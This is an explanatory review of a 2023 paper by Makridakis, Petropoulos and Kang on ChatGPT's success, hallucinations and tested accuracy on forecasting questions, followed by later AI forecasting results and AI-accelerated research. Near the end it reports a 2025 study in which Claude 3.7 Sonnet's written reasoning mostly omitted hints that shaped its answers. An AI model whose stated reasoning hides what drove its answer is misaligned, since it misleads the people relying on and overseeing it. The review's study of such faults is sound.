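# Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang's "Large Language Models: Their Success and Impact" (2023)

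## What the paper is and how it describes language models

*Large Language Models: Their Success and Impact* (2023), by Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang, is a fourteen-page research article about ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, and the kind of AI system it runs on. The authors explain why ChatGPT became so popular, describe its faults, test it on forecasting questions and predict how such systems will affect work and society.

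Spyros Makridakis, Fotios Petropoulos and Yanfei Kang are forecasting researchers. Makridakis works at the University of Nicosia in Cyprus, Petropoulos at Nicosia and the University of Bath in England, and Kang at Beihang University in Beijing. Makridakis and Petropoulos wrote the first draft, and Kang wrote the software and prepared the data. The journal *Forecasting* received the manuscript on 12 July 2023 and published a revised version on 25 August. One of the journal's two reviewers thought it might be the first article to connect ChatGPT with forecasting. In early 2026 the University of Bath's page for the paper showed 54 citations.

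### Why forecasters wrote about ChatGPT

Makridakis is best known for the M competitions, which he and his colleagues have run since 1982 to find out which forecasting methods are most accurate on real data. The organisers collect time series, which are records of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a product's monthly sales. They usually withhold the latest part of each series, ask entrants to forecast it, and score each method by how far its forecasts were from the actual values. The first competition compared 15 methods on 1,001 series, and the fourth, in 2018, used 100,000 series. Petropoulos has also served on the organising team, so he and Makridakis could ask ChatGPT about competitions they knew first-hand and immediately tell whether its answers were right.

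Their other topic was judgmental adjustment, a change that a person makes to a forecast produced by a statistical or machine-learning method. Suppose a statistical method predicts sales of 1,000 units next month, and the sales manager raises the figure to 1,200 because the firm is planning a promotion. The change may be sensible, because the method extends past patterns and has no information about the promotion, but it may also reflect the manager's optimism. Makridakis and colleagues write that attempts to improve such adjustments have had limited success and that overall accuracy has in some cases fallen, citing an earlier study led by Petropoulos. A chatbot that gave good advice on adjustments would be worth money to a firm.

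The paper has five parts. The first covers ChatGPT's success and drawbacks. The second reports questions about the M competitions that the authors put to both ChatGPT and CustomGPT, their own version, which looked up passages from forecasting papers before answering. In the third, they ask both versions for advice on judgmental adjustments, and in the fourth they look ahead. ChatGPT wrote the first four paragraphs of the fifth part, the conclusion, and the authors judged the result "accurate and appropriate". According to the abstract, they gave ChatGPT a condensed version of the paper for this purpose, but they do not mention condensing it in the conclusion.

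In 2023 the three also published a two-page note, *The Impact of Large Language Models like ChatGPT on Forecasting*, in *Foresight*, a magazine of applied forecasting. In it, they speculate about how wider use of these systems will affect the field.

### What a large language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each word that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

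This alone gives a program that continues text but is not yet suited to answering questions. OpenAI (2022) described in its launch announcement how it trained a model to answer them. It started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. People wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. Finally, it adjusted the chatbot by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so that its answers received higher scores.

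A hallucination is an answer that sounds convincing but has no basis in fact. The procedure above can easily produce hallucinations, since the model learns to produce likely text and then text that people rate highly, and a false statement can be both. OpenAI listed the problem at launch and explained why it was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to score against. Training the model to be more cautious led it to decline questions it could have answered correctly. The sample conversations could also mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the person writing the sample draws on their own knowledge. If the model learns to imitate confident answers to questions outside its knowledge, it is in effect learning to make things up.

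### How the authors explain ChatGPT's success

Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang begin with OpenAI's surprise at ChatGPT's success. They quote an oral history in *MIT Technology Review*, according to which the company launched ChatGPT "with zero fanfare" and expected little. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) collected similar accounts in a post for the chatbot's third birthday. He quotes John Schulman of OpenAI, who said in the same oral history that he had expected a following but nothing like mainstream popularity. Greg Brockman, another of the company's leaders, told *Forbes* that nobody there had been "that enamored" of the chatbot, and OpenAI had shelved it for a time in the autumn of 2022. Willison also reproduces a report that staff bet on how many users the chatbot would have in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT reached a million within five days.

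Makridakis and colleagues attribute the success of large language models mainly to their use of plain language. They say anyone can ask a question on any topic in everyday English and get a relevant answer in the same language, as if talking with a friend or colleague. Users can specify the type and length of the answer beforehand, ask for it again or go deeper, and they can ask as many questions as they like for free. They also judge that ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, "does not generate new knowledge" and draws its answers from the text OpenAI trained it on.

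This is a reasonable account, but the authors support it with no survey of users and no comparison with earlier systems. A comparison would have complicated it, because OpenAI already had a model, InstructGPT, that followed instructions in ordinary sentences. OpenAI published both models' replies to a request to describe Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's reply accepted the premise and described Columbus as very excited to be there. ChatGPT's reply pointed out that he had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit. ChatGPT added a conversation in which the user could follow up and the system could object to a mistaken question, and it was available on a free public website. Those parts of the authors' explanation probably account for more of the success than the ability to understand English, though nobody in these sources has measured it.

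"Free" and "no limits" also need qualification. OpenAI had promised free use during what it called a research preview. On 2 February 2023 it announced a $20-a-month subscription for a faster and more stable service, as Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. The think tank ITIF (2023) noted that month that heavy traffic often overloaded ChatGPT's servers, so server capacity limited how many questions a free user could ask.

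The paper's best-known number is ChatGPT's 100 million monthly active users in two months. The authors give no source for it. Hu traces it to analysts at the bank UBS, who used data from Similarweb, a web-traffic firm, and put the average at about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023. The number is therefore an outside estimate, as OpenAI had not published a count. For comparison, TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years.

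The authors conclude from the same number that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer application "to date". This was already doubtful when they submitted the paper on 12 July 2023. Two days earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had announced that Threads, Meta's new social network, had passed 100 million sign-ups in five days. CBS News' *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg says Threads has passed 100 million signups* and Pastis (2023), writing in *Fortune*, both placed Threads ahead of ChatGPT. The record is debatable, because signing up for a service is a weaker test than using it every month, but the authors left the claim unchanged when they revised their text in August.

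The larger point about popularity has held up well. OpenAI announced more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and 1.2 billion by November.

### The drawbacks they name

Makridakis and colleagues briefly list the social objections that LLMs may displace workers, widen wealth inequality, help students cheat, and perpetuate biases and prejudices. They call the first two "conventional criticisms" and examine none of the four at this point, although they return to jobs at the end of the paper.

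Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang call two technical faults the primary drawbacks of LLMs: hallucination and the tendency to give very different answers to the same question in different sessions. The answers vary because the software usually draws each word partly at random, favouring the more probable ones, and a different word early in an answer changes the probabilities of everything after it. Both faults were public knowledge from the first day because OpenAI's announcement listed them as limitations. The authors' contribution was to rank them above the social worries, because a user can't easily tell a true answer from an invented one.

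From this they conclude that ChatGPT "in its current form" could not directly replace a search engine. A search engine shows the user where a statement comes from, but the ChatGPT of early 2023 answered from what it had absorbed in training and gave no sources. The conclusion seems right for that system. Later in the paper they report that Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard had begun to address this by supplying references with their answers, and they expected others to follow.

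In December 2024 OpenAI opened web search to all logged-in free users of ChatGPT, with sources shown alongside the answers (Fortune, 2024). By November 2026 it put ChatGPT's search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's volume, according to Southern's *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (2026). OpenAI did not explain how it had made the comparison, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, and Southern notes that traffic data show something different. Even if the figure were much lower, a great many people would now be using ChatGPT for search, which Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang ruled out in 2023, though this would not show that the answers they get are correct.

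### ChatGPT's list of its own uses

To show what the technology is good for, the authors asked ChatGPT and printed its list of 20 uses. Most involve reading or writing text: translation, customer service (listed twice, the second time under chatbots), creative writing, content for various platforms, help for students and teachers, legal research, monitoring social media, detecting sentiment in customer feedback, inventing stories and characters for games, and acting as a virtual assistant. Several others involve data and decisions, including personal recommendations, research on large datasets, medical diagnosis, fraud detection, investment analysis and predictive modelling. The rest are speech recognition, speech synthesis and the analysis of images and videos.

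Makridakis and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT had left out coding, which they called a substantial capability. When they asked about it, ChatGPT acknowledged the oversight. The omission was strange, because the first sample conversation in OpenAI's launch announcement is about fixing faulty code.

The list also errs in the other direction, which the authors do not mention: it includes abilities that ChatGPT's users did not yet have when ChatGPT produced it. OpenAI began offering image input and spoken replies only on 25 September 2023, a month after the paper came out, and at first only to paying customers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) shows that separate systems handled the speech, one turning the user's voice into text and another reading the answer aloud.

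We should expect mistakes of this kind. When asked about its abilities, an LLM produces a likely answer based on what people have written about AI in general and on the conversations used to tune it. It does not draw on test results or a record of its past work. The GPT-3.5 model behind the first ChatGPT finished training months before ChatGPT existed, so most of its training text could not have described how well ChatGPT performs. The list is probably close to a summary of what people said AI was for.

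ChatGPT's admission about coding adds little. OpenAI had presented the ability to admit mistakes as a feature of the dialogue format, and a chatbot with that tendency may agree that it forgot something whether or not it did. The authors could easily have checked this by asking whether it had also forgotten some task that it could not perform, but they report no such check. They also say that the same question can bring very different answers on different occasions, so a second request might have produced another list. They do warn that the list is not exhaustive. The list is much weaker evidence of what ChatGPT could do than the tests in the middle of the paper, where the authors compared the answers with facts they knew.

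### Which ChatGPT the paper describes

The paper describes the models of early 2023. Eight of its 16 references are news or web articles, which the authors last consulted between 13 February and 22 March of that year. At that time, ChatGPT worked only with text and could not look anything up. According to the timeline in Gergely's *Inside OpenAI*, OpenAI added web browsing and plugins in May 2023 and a tool for running code in July.

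The authors never state which version of ChatGPT they tested or when they asked their questions. They remark that the list of uses "substantially differs" when it comes from "the improved iteration, ChatGPT-4", by which they must mean ChatGPT running on GPT-4, which OpenAI released to paying subscribers in March 2023. The printed list therefore came from the older GPT-3.5. Their praise for a free service also suggests they used GPT-3.5, which is the best guess for the question tests too.

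## Testing ChatGPT on questions about forecasting

*Large Language Models* tests standard ChatGPT, the public chatbot with nothing added, and CustomGPT on 27 questions. Fourteen were about the M competitions, and the authors knew the answers to these. The other thirteen were about judgmental adjustments, and almost all were requests for advice, so there was no answer key. The authors did not ask either system to forecast a particular quantity.

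### How CustomGPT worked

For the M-competition questions, the authors collected 89 papers. They took the special issues that the *International Journal of Forecasting* had devoted to M3, M4 and M5, and added papers from the ScienceDirect database with an M competition in the title. CustomGPT then worked in four steps:

1. The software cut the papers into segments of 3,000 characters, or about 500 words.
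2. It calculated an embedding for each segment. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When someone asked a question, the software looked for the segments closest to it in meaning.
4. It put those segments into a prompt along with the question and sent the prompt to OpenAI's model, which wrote the answer.

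Cosine similarity is the usual measure of closeness, though Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang don't name the measure they used. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, it is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. A result near 1 means the texts are similar, and a result near 0 means they are unrelated. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. If a question is at (0.6, 0.8), a segment at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and a segment at (−0.8, 0.6) scores 0, so the software would pick the first segment.

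This is retrieval, although Makridakis and colleagues call it training. Training changes the numbers inside a model, but here OpenAI's model stayed the same and was given more to read. The comparison is like one between a student who sits an exam from memory and the same student with the textbook open at a relevant page. It doesn't show how well a model would do if someone trained it on the forecasting literature, as Makridakis and colleagues hope will happen one day.

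### Questions with known answers

The table shows five of the fourteen M-competition questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Standard ChatGPT | CustomGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which M competition had the most teams? | M5 | M4, with over 1,000 participants | M5 |
| How many teams entered the M5 accuracy track? | 5,507 | 4,747 | 5,507 |
| Which accuracy measures did M4 use? | sMAPE, MASE, OWA | sMAPE, MASE, "Geometric Mean" | sMAPE, MASE, OWA, ranks |
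| Which accuracy measure did M5 use? | WRMSSE | WRMSSE and two wrong ones | WRMSSE, MASE, RMSE |
| What is M6? | A contest in forecasting and investing with 100 financial assets | An annual contest, since 2010, on one economic or financial series | Correct |

Standard ChatGPT's mistakes were hard to spot without knowing the subject. Asked who won the M5 accuracy track, it named Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos. Both are real forecasters and belonged to the team that came second in M4, but neither entered M5. ChatGPT also placed them at the wrong university, the University of Sydney, though it had the right country. It gave a plausible but entirely invented account of M6, including past targets such as monthly retail sales and quarterly GDP. The answers probably came from GPT-3.5, which finished training in 2022, the year M6 began, so the model had little or nothing to draw on.

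ChatGPT's answer to the question about M4's measures left out OWA, the overall weighted average, which the organisers used to rank the entries. It also included a measure that no M competition has used. OWA combines sMAPE, which expresses the error as a percentage, and MASE, which compares the error with that of a very simple forecast. Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang called CustomGPT's answer "impeccable", but their table of correct answers lists MSIS, a measure for forecast ranges, instead of OWA, so marking the answers from that table would lead to a different verdict from the one in the text.

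CustomGPT made its one clear factual error on M5, where it gave the correct measure, WRMSSE, but added two that the competition did not explicitly use. The three are closely related, and papers on M5 could easily discuss them all. Retrieval finds passages on the right topic, but the model still has to work out which details in them answer the question.

Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang give no overall score, but by a reader's count from their descriptions, nine of standard ChatGPT's fourteen answers and one of CustomGPT's contained factual errors. The count includes errors in details that the question did not ask for. For example, when asked how many time series M3 contained, ChatGPT correctly answered 3,003 but also named the wrong organiser and journal. The count excludes answers that missed the point without saying anything clearly false, such as ChatGPT's reply about the main findings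 of M5, which covered other competitions instead.

On eight questions, exactly one of the two systems made a factual error, and each time it was standard ChatGPT. If both had been equally prone to error, the chance of standard ChatGPT being the one that erred all eight times would have been 1 in 256. The difference is probably real, though Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang chose questions that their 89 papers could answer, which gave CustomGPT the best possible conditions.

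ChatGPT also did much better on the older competition. It gave the correct facts on all three questions about M3 alone, whose results came out in 2000, but properly answered none of the five about M5 alone, whose main paper dates from 2022. This is probably because its training text contained two decades of writing about M3 and very little about M5. Retrieval helps most in cases like this, when the facts are published but too recent or obscure for the model to have learned them.

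### Advice on adjusting forecasts

For the questions about judgmental adjustments, the authors gave CustomGPT a different collection of 166 papers. They judged the answers on usefulness and completeness and concluded that standard ChatGPT might deserve a C and CustomGPT a B-. They added that the grade could be lower for questions about specific situations.

CustomGPT earned its better grade with more specific answers. When Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang asked for reading on how to adjust monthly sales forecasts, ChatGPT suggested three textbooks and two journals, while CustomGPT listed eight papers with their findings. On how to run a meeting about adjustments, ChatGPT recommended an agenda, background information and a follow-up plan, advice that applies to any meeting. CustomGPT recommended treating the statistical forecast as the default and requiring anyone who wants to change it to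 justify the change, which a manager could start doing immediately.

Both systems did less well when given a concrete case. In one, the sales manager wants to raise the statistical forecast by 7.5%, the production manager wants to cut it by 5.5%, and the finance manager wants no change. The average of these adjustments is an increase of about 0.7%, and the median is zero. Either way of combining the opinions leaves the forecast almost unchanged, and the firm should depart from it only if one of the managers knows something that the others don't.

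Neither model suggested a number of units in the advice the authors report. ChatGPT suggested reviewing the data, encouraging collaboration and building a consensus. CustomGPT gave much the same advice, but said the decision should combine "quantitative analysis and informed judgment". The rule CustomGPT had given for meetings in general would have settled this disagreement by keeping 1,000 units unless the sales manager or the production manager could point to a reason for a change, such as a promotion or a lost customer. As far as the authors report, CustomGPT did not apply that rule when asked about this disagreement.

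The same thing happened when the question was about a competitor cutting its price by 7.5%. Both systems recommended looking at past sales and then adjusting the forecast, without showing how to calculate the adjustment. A useful answer would have explained the calculation. If past data showed, for example, that every 1% cut by this competitor reduced the firm's sales by 0.4%, the forecast should come down by 3%.

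One of the thirteen questions had a correct answer. Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang asked for a summary of a paper by Petropoulos and two colleagues on how experts behave after a forecast adjustment goes badly wrong. Standard ChatGPT named the wrong co-authors and reported that experts become more cautious and adjust less, but the paper had found that they become more likely to make very large adjustments. CustomGPT, which had the paper in its collection, summarised it correctly. A firm that relied on ChatGPT's summary would have expected its managers to be cautious when it most needed to check their adjustments.

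### The conclusion that ChatGPT wrote

ChatGPT's four paragraphs for the paper's conclusion total fewer than 300 words and cover its own success, the M-competition questions, the advice questions and the future of the technology in turn. They contain no evident factual mistake, and the authors' favourable verdict is mostly fair. But they omit the grades, and they include CustomGPT's more specific advice without mentioning that the authors found neither system's advice exceptional, which matters more to a firm thinking of using one.

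Makridakis and colleagues take this success as further support for training a model on the material of the task. But ChatGPT had again received the material in its prompt, without being trained on it. Summarising a supplied text is easier than recalling facts about M5, and the good result here fits with CustomGPT's good results on the M competitions.

### What the tests can support

The design has several weaknesses. Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang appear to have asked each question only once. ChatGPT's answers vary, so repeating the test might have produced seven or eleven errors instead of nine. The three researchers also knew which system had written each answer. This matters little when grading a fact anyone can check, such as the number of teams in M5, but much more when choosing between a C and a B-. Petropoulos had written some of the research on judgmental adjustment, and researchers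 are likely to be impressed by a system that repeats their field's advice.

The journal published the reports of its two anonymous reviewers alongside *Large Language Models*, and both reviewers wanted more precise measures of accuracy. One asked for a table comparing the two systems' accuracy on each type of M-competition question, and a similar table for the advice questions. This reviewer also asked why the authors had not tested Google's Bard, and found their selection of literature thin and somewhat biased. The other reviewer asked them to quantify each system's accuracy so that other researchers could repeat the work.

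The final version only partly meets these requests. Its three tables list the entries, time series and main accuracy measures of M3, M4 and M5. These are the correct answers, and the paper doesn't report how often either system gave them. It also has no table for the advice questions and doesn't explain Bard's absence. It does add a limitation about bias in the literature, in nearly the reviewer's own words.

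The M-competition test still supports the conclusion that standard ChatGPT in 2023 was unreliable on specialist facts, especially recent ones, and that supplying relevant passages removed most of its errors. This difference in factual accuracy is large enough to be credible despite the weaknesses of the design. The difference between a C and a B- is too small for that, and showing that CustomGPT gave better advice would require repeated answers, graded blind by several people.

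### Can language models forecast?

In August 2023, the month the paper came out, other researchers were already testing whether chatbots could forecast, rather than what they knew about forecasting. Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru (2023), in *Human vs Large Language Models*, asked 123 business students and five chatbots to forecast the sales of 24 products from an Australian food manufacturer. Each forecaster saw 24 periods of past sales and a statistical forecast for the next period, and was told whether the product would be on promotion and whether competitors' activity would push sales up or down. The task was a small-scale version of judgmental adjustment, and the researchers could measure the error because they knew the actual sales.

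The average percentage error of ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 was nearly 15 percentage points higher than the students', after allowing for differences in sales volume. Meta's Llama 2 was about 9 points worse than the students. GPT-4 was less than one point worse, a difference that could easily be chance, and Bing and Bard did not differ significantly from the students either. With only 24 forecasts from each chatbot, the experiment could have missed a moderate gap, and the students had a year or two of business experience, so they were not seasoned managers. Even so, the choice of model clearly mattered a lot, and Makridakis and colleagues had probably tested one of the weak ones.

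Later work has mostly moved from sales to events, such as whether a company will go bankrupt by a certain date. The forecaster gives a probability, and researchers usually score it with the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

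Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on 464 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and gave each model summaries of the news. OpenAI's o3 did best on the main set of questions, with a score of 0.135 (lower is better). Lu concluded that experts were still far ahead, at 0.0225, but that figure is their median score across questions, while o3's is evidently an average. Medians make forecasters look better than averages do, because most forecasts score well and a few score very badly. For example, four scores of 0.01 and one of 0.81 have a median of 0.01 and an average of 0.17. Lu also reports the experts' average, which was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered, slightly worse than o3's average on a larger set. Lu's data therefore do not show that experts were far ahead.

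The better evidence comes from contests that set questions before anyone knows the answers. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a continuing test of this kind, with 1,000 questions at a time. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from public data such as share prices and records of protests. In the first round, the best model did clearly worse than superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the gap had narrowed by October 2025, when GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). It also reported that the models had overtaken the general public, and it expected them to catch up with superforecasters in late 2026.

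AI systems matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on the questions taken from markets and forecasting sites.

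Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed this. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it provides superforecasters' forecasts to clients, but it fairly pointed out that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little. Discussion and updating are normally a large part of their work. The institute itself acknowledged that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

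Good Judgment also asked whether the leading systems were simply copying market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined this for the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none had reliably beaten the market price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. AI systems that match superforecasters on these questions may therefore be doing little more than staying close to the market, and so may the superforecasters.

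In Metaculus's own contests, a team of its best forecasters and the best AI systems, or bots, answer the same new questions each season, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten leading bots trailed the human team by 20 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome, so a deficit of 20 means the bots' probability was about 18% lower than the humans'. The deficit was down to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), 0.26 points in the summer, which is far too small to distinguish from zero. The best individual people are still slightly ahead, as they took the top four places in a combined ranking of people and bots.

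By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as teams of expert forecasters on questions of this kind. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, changed his mind. In August he reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI systems held five of the top ten places in an ongoing Metaculus tournament. He works with a company that builds one such system, and he warned that tournament placings are not strict head-to-head tests.

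He explains that an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. In one case, his company's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. Cassi's system works similarly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, discards what is old or irrelevant, and combines the forecasts of several models. This is far more elaborate than CustomGPT's search through 89 papers, but both systems find relevant text before the model answers.

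## Predictions about the technology and about jobs, checked against the record

Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang expected language models to overcome some of the faults they had found. They based three of their technical predictions on a *Forbes* article by Rob Toews, a venture capitalist, who expected models that improve themselves, models that back up their answers with references, and "sparse" models that use only part of their network for each prompt. The paper's description matches his 2023 article, *The Next Generation Of Large Language Models*, but its reference list links to an article of his from 2020.

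The authors add fairly little to the three predictions. They connect self-improvement with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks, and note that Bing and Bard already gave references. They also call for models that can explain their reasoning, and propose a forecasting model called ForecastGPT.

### Models that improve themselves

Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang cite a 2022 experiment by academics and Google researchers as evidence that models could learn on their own. The model answered each practice question many times. The researchers treated its most common answer as correct, so nobody had to supply the right answers, and then trained the model further on the reasoning that had led to that answer. The weakness of this method is that when the most common answer is wrong, the model learns the mistake.

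Developers have made more progress on tasks where something outside the model can check the answer. In coding, for example, a model can make thousands of attempts at a program and learn from those that pass its tests. This training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

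AI systems also do a growing part of the research that produces their successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's original measurements showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

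A model with a long time horizon could do much of the work of AI research, but the time horizon doesn't measure how much faster the research goes as a result. METR studied this speedup inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

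Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, progress must be at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI doing the research must plausibly be part of the reason. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, says she thinks the company has already crossed the threshold.

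The prediction of self-improvement has therefore held up well, although self-improvement has happened differently than in the 2022 experiment. Models now help build the next models at companies where people still do part of the research.

### Whether language models produce new knowledge

The remark that ChatGPT "does not generate new knowledge" was probably a fair description of the system in early 2023. Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang based it on the fact that ChatGPT drew its answers from its training text. The same reasoning would apply to later language models, but their mathematical results in 2026 show that learning from existing text doesn't prevent a model from generating new knowledge.

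Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes one of the clearest cases. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both have more terms, but they still differ only in the minus signs on some of the determinant's terms.

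That small difference greatly affects how many operations the calculation needs. A computer can find the determinant of a table with *n* rows using a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a fixed power of *n*. The new proofs show that no such method exists for the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3)) for some positive constant *c*. This eventually exceeds any fixed power *n*^*k*, which equals exp(*k* log *n*), because (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually overtakes *k* log *n* however large *k* is. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

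On the same day three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, posted a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. The problem had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and described their own work as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that a few days earlier the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

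Mathematicians can know that a result is true before anyone understands it. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October, and Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs. But Lean has verified some of those proofs, including the two of VP ≠ VNP, so mathematicians know that those statements are true, which they could not have learned from any text that existed before.

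### Hallucination and references

Makridakis and colleagues were more pessimistic about hallucination. They cite Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, for the view that AI may first need fundamentally different methods that give it common sense and genuine understanding. Their source is a keynote from July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

He has since made the argument more precise. Suppose each word a model writes has a chance *e* of making the answer wrong. An answer of *n* words is then right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 words would be right only 37% of the time. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Both assumptions are doubtful, since a model can reread and correct its work, or look something up.

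Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang's own test had already suggested a simpler remedy, which was to give an ordinary language model relevant passages. When CustomGPT received them, the number of answers with factual errors fell from nine to one. OpenAI's measurements from 2025 show a similar improvement. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier models, GPT-4o answered 38% correctly from memory, and a version with web search answered 90%.

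Training a model to decline questions also helps. Later in 2025, OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA without search. The older one, o4-mini, was wrong on 75% of the questions and declined 1%. A small version of GPT-5 was wrong on 26% and declined 52%. They answered nearly the same share correctly, 24% and 22%, so the newer model made fewer errors mainly because it declined more questions.

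Errors therefore fell a great deal without a fundamental change of method. This does not show that language models can eliminate them altogether, and a 10% error rate with search is still far too high for many uses.

Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang sensibly warn that even 99% accuracy may not be enough. If each statement independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a report with 20 statements has an 18% chance of at least one error, and a report with 100 has a 63% chance. How much this matters depends on whether the errors are easy to catch. The proof checker Lean rejects a faulty proof however often the model produces one, but nothing comparable exists for a medical recommendation or a sales forecast.

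The prediction that references would spread has come true, though it was a safe one because two of the largest companies had already started providing them. References are only a partial substitute, since they let the reader check an answer but do not make it correct, and the model can choose them badly. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz read one of OpenAI's October proofs, on a problem she had worked on for many years, and found its citations "often irrelevant and confusing", even though the proof has a Lean certificate.

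### Sparse models and explanations

A sparse model is divided into many smaller networks, called experts. For each word or piece of a word, a component called a router picks a few experts to do the calculation. The model can then store a great deal without a matching increase in computation. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It uses 37 billion of them at a time, or about 6%. The paper's prediction about sparse models was right, but it was largely a forecast that an existing technique would spread, since Google had published a sparse language model with more than a trillion parameters in 2021.

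The authors also wanted the "black box" opened, but there has been much less progress on that. They argued that people in fields such as healthcare need to know why a system gave its answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, which looks like an explanation but may leave out what determined the answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to exam questions. When its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. A doctor who relied on such reasoning could be badly misled about how the model reached a diagnosis.

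### ForecastGPT

The authors' final goal was ForecastGPT, a language model trained on the whole forecasting literature to give informed and complete answers about forecasting. They proposed it for advice on methods, not for making forecasts.

Progress in AI forecasting has largely come without special models trained on research papers. The AI systems that matched expert forecasters in 2026 use general models that search for current information and combine several forecasts. For numerical series such as sales, Amazon built Chronos and Google built TimesFM, both trained on large collections of time series. A general model with search can also look up the forecasting literature when it needs it, so there is much less reason to train a special model on it.

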